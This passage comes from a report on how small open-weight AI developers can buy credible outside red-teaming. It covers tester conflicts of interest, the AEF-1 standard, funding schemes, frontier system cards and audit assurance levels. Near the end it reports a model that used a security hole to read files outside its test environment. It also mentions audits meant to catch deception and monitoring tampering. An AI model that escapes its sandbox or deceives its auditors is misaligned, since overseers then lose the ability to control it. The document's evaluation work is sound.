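Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

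The old system's rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Accreditation and rotation clearly weren't enough while the plants still chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed, or whether a central fund would be enough without the repeat readings. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

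The lesson carries over to AI only in part. A second tester can measure a chimney's emissions again to check the first reading, but a red team searches for unknown flaws. Another team can rerun the recorded prompts to check a reported failure rate, but can't easily prove that the first team stopped looking too soon. The plants also faced fines or closure for a bad result, whereas a small developer usually volunteers for testing. A developer that wants to find and fix flaws gains nothing from a lenient tester. It has more reason to want one when it plans to show the report to customers or funders.

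### Does a small fee make the tester more independent?

A tester has little reason to flatter a client that provides only a small share of its income. A $40,000 engagement would be about 0.04% of the nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue that Alice claims. For a consultant who does 12 such jobs a year, it would be about 8% of income. Research on credit ratings supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

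But the Gujarat audits were cheap too. Plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said before the experiment that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That price was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them. Although each plant's fee was small, auditors who wanted business had to compete with cheap, undemanding rivals. For a small developer, the more likely danger is a tester who does too little work for the money, and the best protection is a full record of what the tester tried.

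### When the tester also sells the remedy

Some conflicts of interest push testers to exaggerate, because frightening results are good advertising for a company that also sells protection. Enkrypt AI sells both tests and guardrails. In May 2025 it red-teamed Mistral's Pixtral models, which take images as well as text, and reported that they were far more likely than leading closed models to give dangerous answers about child sexual exploitation and weapons.

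This doesn't make the Pixtral findings wrong. Companies that build guardrails have to study attacks, so they may be better at finding real flaws than a neutral tester with less experience. Mistral published Pixtral's weights, so outsiders could repeat the test if they had the prompts and scoring rules. They would also need to check that the comparison with closed models was fair, because those models often run behind filters that a downloaded model lacks.

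A developer that publishes weights has another reason to be wary of a report that recommends the tester's guardrails. The flaw may be real, but most guardrails are filters separate from the model, so they won't protect downloaded copies. The developer should ask for repairs to the model itself, such as more safety training, and have someone else retest it.

Enron is the standard example of the risk when a firm sells two services to one client. The energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting as for the audit. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk losing a valuable client. Enron later collapsed, wiping out thousands of jobs and pensions.

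The comparison with Andersen fits a frontier laboratory with large, recurring contracts better than a small developer that buys one test. Andersen had reason to make its client look better, but a tester that also sells guardrails may want a new customer's model to look worse. Once the developer has bought the guardrail, the tester is more likely to be too lenient than too harsh, because a bad retest would embarrass it. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid official verifiers to sell repairs or advice to the companies they test, an idea they borrow from US rules for financial auditors.

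### When a laboratory owns the tester

OpenAI bought Promptfoo and now controls a free tool that people also use to test its rivals' models. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. OpenAI could neglect attacks that its own models handle badly, or favour attacks that make other models look worse. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

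Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, responded to concerns about ownership in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promising that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting many companies' models. The open code protects users more than the promise does, because they can read the tests, compare versions and keep an old copy. But users can't make OpenAI write new attacks for bare open-weight models. A developer can reduce that risk by also running garak or Inspect, which have different owners.

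Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, raises a similar problem. It presented itself as an independent evaluator when it agreed to test models for the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. Meta then bought a large minority stake in Scale in 2025. That stake gives Scale a reason to favour Meta's models, but it isn't evidence that any score changed. A small developer might worry more about confidentiality, and may want to ask who could see its unreleased weights.

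A laboratory can influence a tester it doesn't own by being a major client. Alice, for example, works for several leading laboratories, so a small developer's competitors may pay it far more than the developer does. The developer should ask the tester to name any large clients with competing models, or at least to say whether it has any.

### Future access and withheld results

Brundage and colleagues say that testers who want access to a laboratory's next model may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lead the laboratory to refuse it. They don't show that any tester gave in to this pressure. A small open-weight developer has much less power over testers, because they can download its next model after release, but it still controls early access and may control the servers too.

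Control of the servers matters because a tester needs to repeat tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent. This partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes being able to repeat tests and continue the work. An open-weight developer can solve much of the problem by giving the tester the model files and paying for computing that the tester controls.

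Contracts can distort what the public sees more directly than a tester's fear of losing access. A contract may let the developer delay or block a bad report, so that readers see only the good ones. Readers usually can't check the terms because the contracts are confidential.

When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, OpenAI could veto publication, and METR disclosed the one change it made at OpenAI's request. This is evidence that OpenAI had control over what was published, but not that METR's conclusion was distorted.

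A fair contract can let the developer remove working attacks from the public report, but not hide the failure rate or the fact that the test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that a developer's control over the tester's notes and records can also undermine the assessment.

### When the companies under test help run the benchmark

MLCommons gets money from member companies and grades models made by companies that help design its tests. Joaquin Vanschoren and Peter Mattson chair its safety working group, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. Vanschoren is an academic at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Mattson is a senior engineer at Google and the president of MLCommons.

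The published grades don't show any obvious favouritism. In the first results, Google's model did no better than those from Anthropic and Microsoft. This is weak evidence, because there are few grades and outsiders can't repeat the official test, which is kept secret to stop developers from cheating. Repeat measurement of that sort exposed the auditors in Gujarat.

Any industry influence would be more likely to affect the design of the test than a single company's grade. For example, members might all prefer a benchmark without expert attackers because they would score better on it. But the companies know a lot about how models fail, so a test designed without them might be worse.

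### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit evaluator founded and chairs the forum. The standard includes a checklist that shows readers the conditions in which an evaluation took place.

| Subject | What AEF-1 asks for |
|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended use of the model, and ideally access to its internal states |
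| Resources | Enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests |
| Freedom | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results |
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Disclosure | The evaluator reports conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's shares in it or staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor |

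The first three rows follow the summary by Adan and colleagues. The other two come from clauses quoted or described in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard also bars people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company being tested.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. All three helped found the forum, and no commercial red-teaming company appears to have adopted it. The letter sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside frontier companies. Under those terms, the companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.

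Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found three cases in which this difference mattered:

- A METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, though Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures.
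- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. METR's AEF-1 checklist for the report didn't mention the earlier job.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let it do the work. Bak-Coleman notes that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

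Nonprofit evaluators can still have ties to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. METR refuses money from AI companies, but that rule doesn't cover every donor who owns shares in one. These ties are evidence of incentives and of how outsiders may see the evaluators, but Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of them changed a finding.

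A small developer can still use AEF-1 by asking a commercial tester to complete the checklist, at little cost. It should also ask about past jobs, current job talks and any control by competitors, and whether the tester treats an ordinary client's fee as financial control, since most commercial testers depend on such fees.

### Other ways to pay for testing

Most proposals would stop the developer from choosing its own tester. Whether they would help small developers depends on who qualifies for a test and how the fees work.

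| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | Likely effect on a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | A free or cheap test, if the fund accepts small models |
| Compulsory levy | A public or independent body | Affordable if fees rise with size, but a high flat fee could stop a release |
| Insurance | The insurer | Little help to a group with no insurance |
| Accredited verifier | Usually the developer | An easier choice of tester, but perhaps a higher price |

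Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the testers. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. At the same rate, a developer with $1 million in such spending would owe $500. Small developers could afford that, but it wouldn't cover the cost of a test, so the large ones would need to subsidize them. The plan is for frontier companies and doesn't provide for such a subsidy.

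A voluntary fund also depends on its donors. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta put an initial $130 million into a separate trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues prefer compulsory fees on a sliding scale, with a separate body to assign the testers and a reserve to pay for repeat tests. Several of them work for companies that sell evaluation services, so they might gain from a law requiring these fees.

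A compulsory system could do harm if it treated every developer alike. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups without the capacity for even a basic audit might decide not to launch their products. Most volunteer groups could not afford to spend $70,000 on testing, the fuller budget for a 15-person company. Kalkar and colleagues would require independent verification only where the risk justifies it, which would probably exempt most writing assistants but not a specialised biology model.

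Insurers have reason to want accurate tests because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that pass a credible assessment. But a university group that gives away its weights may have no insurance, so a discount would not give it a reason to be tested. Insurers also care about harms that lead to claims, but a victim may never trace the harm to a modified copy of an open model. Stronger liability law could change this, but it might also discourage small groups from releasing models.

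Accreditation would help buyers who can't judge a tester's skill. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, the head of an AI auditing firm, says clients can't really tell which firms can do the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to handle both accreditation and funding. Combining them makes sense, because accredited auditors in Gujarat still produced false reports while their clients paid them.

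American states have begun with accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets the state approve independent verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a voluntary programme with up to five verifiers. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but only for large frontier developers. None of these laws requires small developers to buy a test or provides money for one.

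Small developers could try a cheaper version of the Gujarat system. Ten of them could each pay $41,600, the price of 20 days' testing in the fuller budget, to a university or nonprofit that would assign the testers at random. Having a different tester recheck one in five models, spending five days on each at $10,400 per model, would add an average of $2,080 per developer, or 5%. Nobody appears to offer this yet, and finding testers who suited every model would take some work.

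### What to ask before signing

A developer should ask the tester to put the following in writing, and to allow publication of the answers with the results:

- **Owners and investors.** The tester should name any AI company that owns part of it, and say who could see the model before release.
- **Other income.** It should state roughly what share of its revenue comes from this developer and from competing developers, and whether it sells filters, repairs or advice.
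- **Staff ties.** It should list jobs, consulting work and shares in the developer or its competitors over the past four years, including close relatives' shares and any current job talks.
- **Payment.** The fee should be the same whatever the result. In a bounty contest, someone who earns nothing from the rewards should judge the entries.
- **Publication.** The contract should say who can delay or edit the report, for how long and for what reasons. The public version should mention any part that the developer removed.
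- **Records.** The tester should let someone else check a sample of its logs.

The developer should also disclose every outside test it commissioned for that version of the model, including tests it stopped early. Readers can't learn this from any one tester, and without the disclosure they can't tell whether a clean report came from the only test or was the best of three.

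## Can purchased testing match a frontier laboratory's own programme?

A small developer can't buy a frontier laboratory's whole testing programme. It can buy as many hours of outside red-teaming as a laboratory gets from one of its contractors, but the laboratory also has staff who test the model throughout training, panels of scientists, and defences it can change after release. Most weak general-purpose models don't need all of this, but a specialised model in a dangerous field may need the panels of scientists, which are the hardest part to buy.

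### What two laboratories did before release

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model in September 2026 and published a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic released the same model weights under two names: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, with extra filters for biology and hacking, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers seven areas, including catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, and whether the model deceives people or gets round restrictions.

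Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It tested several versions saved during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, to see what the model could do when it didn't refuse. Biologists and chemists from inside and outside the company then worked through weapons scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

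Other biology tests compared the model with people, or compared different groups of people using the model. In one exercise, biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists. For a test of designing genetic sequences, Dyno Therapeutics supplied results from 57 skilled people it had assessed since 2018.

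The hacking tests show how much effort goes into elicitation. On one benchmark, Anthropic gave the model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and ran it 410 times, with up to 300 turns per run. In half the runs, Anthropic used software to prompt the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This raised the model's average from 11.8 to 12.6 of the benchmark's 16 steps. The model produced a full working attack in 222 runs.

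Four outside organisations did the work in the table.

| Tester | Effort | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Ten working days of access | Probably more capable than any public model, but probably not able to automate AI research fully |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with help from a weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
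| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working attacks, and useful answers to two questions |

METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, according to Anthropic, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, without finding a universal jailbreak.

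OpenAI began acting on its tests of GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model to the public. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it "Critical" for hacking, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra might be this capable, it tightened security around saved versions, monitored all the model's work with tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. It paused any work that didn't meet these requirements.

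OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a continuing cycle of internal and external red-teaming, repairs and retests of jailbreaks found earlier. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it hadn't used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. On OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

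Neither company cancelled its release. Anthropic set the public model's hacking filters cautiously enough to block some harmless work, and restricted help with biology research that could also be used to make weapons. OpenAI extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. Most of these changes were to filters, monitoring and access controls, which a developer can't enforce on people who download a model.

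### How a purchased test compares

The table sets these programmes beside the fuller first-year budget for a company of 15 people, about $70,000.

| | Frontier laboratory | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Written danger thresholds that carry over from one model to the next | A few pages written with the tester |
| Elicitation | Versions without safeguards, long runs with tools, many attempts | Mostly prompting, unless the contract includes fine-tuning |
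| Expertise | Panels in biology, chemistry and hacking | One general tester, and a subject expert for five days |
| Computing | Hundreds of long agent runs on a single benchmark | Enough for chatbot tests and a few agent runs |
| Time | Tests throughout training, plus outside contracts | 20 days of outside testing |
| Retesting after fixes | Old attacks tried again on new models | Five days, once |
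| Response after release | New filters, account restrictions, bug bounties | A corrected version that people may not install |

The small developer compares best on hours of outside attack. Its twenty days come to 160 hours, more than twice the 74 hours Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1. At the budget's rate of $260 an hour, those 74 hours would have cost about $19,000. The longer test would not necessarily be as good, because Trajectory Labs already had tasks from testing earlier Claude models and had Anthropic's staff to check its findings.

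The 1,000 hours that outsiders spent on Fable 5 would cost about $260,000 at the same rate. If a flaw takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, that much testing would have about a 37% chance of missing it, compared with 85% for 160 hours.

The rest of the programme would be harder to buy. Brundage and colleagues judge that outside testers of frontier AI apply only a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams, with less computing power, fewer people and fewer specialised tools. The testers rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes get only days. This judgement rests partly on experience, and nobody has measured the fraction. It also describes work for some of the richest AI companies, where outside tests add to a large internal effort, while a small developer may have no internal testing at all.

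Thresholds are the easiest part to copy, because the laboratories publish them. Anthropic's lower threshold for biology and chemistry applies to models that give people with basic technical training significant help in making a known weapon. The higher one applies to models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. A small developer can adopt the lower threshold, give its expert the same 0-to-4 scale, and decide beforehand what score would stop the release. This costs almost nothing and makes the expert's five days much more useful. The developer can also send its tester partly trained versions, as Black Forest Labs did.

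The laboratories' programmes have weaknesses too. Anthropic's helpful-only version still refused or did badly on a small share of the biology tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges modestly reduced confidence in the results. OpenAI configured a set of health tests wrongly and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them. A small developer should expect similar mistakes and ask its tester to run a few tasks with known answers first.

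### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the model's safety, so an audit could reach a high level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical length and rough cost | What the auditors examine | What they could still miss |
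|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One system, through prompts, with some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Several systems, some model internals, training records and staff in several departments | Problems in the parts they didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
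| AAL-3, high | Several years, probably several million dollars a year | All models and their internals, with authority to look into anything | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, probably several million dollars a year | Everything, including the computer hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable straight away, and thought AAL-2 would be possible within months if companies and auditors invested in it. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

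The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers get. At the top two levels, the auditor tries to rule out deliberate deception as well as mistakes.

An MLCommons grade doesn't reach AAL-1. The official test uses secret prompts, as an AAL-1 audit would, but nobody reads the developer's internal documents, interviews its staff or measures dangerous capabilities. The scale has no level for such a grade or for an automated scan.

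Two-week commercial engagements come closer to AAL-1, but most would also fall short because the tester usually attacks the model without checking the developer's claims about how it trained the model or decided to release it. A developer could narrow the gap by handing over its training records and test results, answering questions, and asking the tester to measure dangerous capabilities. The $70,000 budget is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate for AAL-1, although a company with one model and 15 staff would give the auditor much less to examine than a frontier laboratory would.

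The assurance level of a nonprofit's evaluation depends on what the nonprofit did. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report reached AAL-1. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also involved limited access, private information and an interview, but METR stated that it wasn't checking whether Anthropic complied with any threshold. METR's tests of DeepSeek's models, done without the company's cooperation, were evaluations and not audits.

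The scale fits open-weight developers poorly because it is meant for closed models from large companies. Its higher levels combine more access to the model with more knowledge of the company. A tester with downloaded weights has something close to AAL-3 access to the model but may know nothing about its training data or the decision to release it, so no single level describes the tester's position. A report on an open model should therefore state separately what the tester could do with the model and what they learned about the developer.

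Some of the work at higher levels is much easier for an open model. At AAL-2, auditors have to use statistical signatures of a hosted model's behaviour to confirm that it is the same one they tested. With published weights, anyone can compare a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if the developer alters the weights. However, the checksum provides no information about the altered versions that other people make.

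The scale also gives great weight to examining the whole company, since a laboratory may use riskier models internally than the one it shows to auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 audit can reveal more about a company that does little besides develop the audited system. Many small developers fit that description. An auditor may be able to interview everyone involved within a day, and a volunteer group has no board decisions for the auditor to reconstruct.

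### Why the gap matters

Outside testing works best for a client that already knows how to test, a lesson Brundage and colleagues draw from penetration testing. Hired experts can find serious flaws that a skilled security team has missed, but they don't replace the team's own work.

The client's own staff still have to judge what outside testers find. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one was permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had obtained only pieces of help that Anthropic's policy also allowed. Six of these produced no working attack, and a weaker model supplied the critical steps in the other four. Anthropic could therefore decide that none was a serious failure of its safeguards. An outsider might disagree, especially since Anthropic both wrote the policy and judged the result, but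 Anthropic at least had a policy and people who could apply it.

A developer without such people might retrain its model to fix a harmless answer and make the model worse, or dismiss a real danger because the transcript looked like ordinary programming. The budget allows 20 days of the company's own engineering time, but the engineers may not know enough about hacking or biology to judge a disputed finding. The developer should pay the tester or expert to help decide what to repair, and leave time for the repairs before release.

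Releasing the weights creates a bigger problem, because the laboratories rely heavily on defences that an open-weight developer can't keep in place. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages. With no system prompt, the model gave an unsafe answer to 5.3% of them. In Anthropic's own app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 0.5%. The grading was deliberately strict, so the rates may overstate the danger. Still, a few paragraphs of instructions removed about nine-tenths of the failures, and anyone who downloads an open model can delete such instructions.

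After release, Anthropic can respond to new jailbreaks by changing its filters, and OpenAI makes its model refuse more hacking requests from accounts it considers risky. Both companies can tolerate missing some flaws before release because they have a chance of limiting the damage later. An open-weight developer lacks these controls after release, so if its model is equally dangerous, its first test needs to be better than a laboratory's.

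This also affects which part of a frontier programme is worth copying. Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with its filters running. Anthropic's testing of the model without safeguards is the better precedent for open-weight models, and it required scientists, long agent runs and careful elicitation.

### When less testing is enough

Matching a frontier laboratory's testing is the wrong goal for a developer whose model can do much less harm. Even Anthropic may skip its most demanding studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, when a new model doesn't advance the frontier, because it reasons that the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best, so their recommended minimum of AAL-1 doesn't apply to most small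 developers' models.

Small developers can use the same reasoning. Anthropic knows roughly what a weaker model might do because it has already tested stronger ones of its own, while a small developer has to rely on public tests of other open models. If the new model is clearly weaker than those models in the relevant dangerous fields, a scan, a few days with a human tester and an expert's check of the comparison may be enough.

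Having the weights can also help testers do more with a small budget. Brundage and colleagues describe several problems for testers who rely on a company's servers. Strict usage limits slow them down, and faults may appear only after a test has run for hours. The company may update the model during a test and spoil the earlier results, or switch without notice to a weaker version when the servers are busy. A tester with a copy of the weights avoids these problems, though someone has to set up and pay for the hardware. The tester can also fine-tune the model and repeat a test years later on exactly the same file.

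These advantages don't make up for a lack of expertise in a field such as virology. But for a general chatbot, a competent tester with the model's weights and three weeks to work could learn things that a better-funded team with access only to a hosted version could not.

An outside result may also be easier to believe than a laboratory's own, even if the laboratory worked harder. Most of the results for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the company that was about to sell it. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about companies that certify their own products. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing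 346 people. Boeing had plenty of engineers, so their concerns weren't overruled for lack of expertise.

Outside testers find useful information even at frontier laboratories with large testing programmes. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model use a security hole to read files beyond its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. One case can't show how often outsiders notice what insiders miss.

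For a small developer, the credibility of purchased testing depends on the tester's independence and on publishing the test's limits along with the result. A frontier laboratory's system card covers far more, but the reader has to take more of it on trust.

The case for lighter testing is weakest for specialised models, and Brundage and colleagues suggest separate audit thresholds for them. A small group with a strong biology model may need specialist testing that a much larger company could skip for an ordinary chatbot. If the group can't afford specialists or persuade a nonprofit to help, it can keep the weights private until someone qualified has tested the model.
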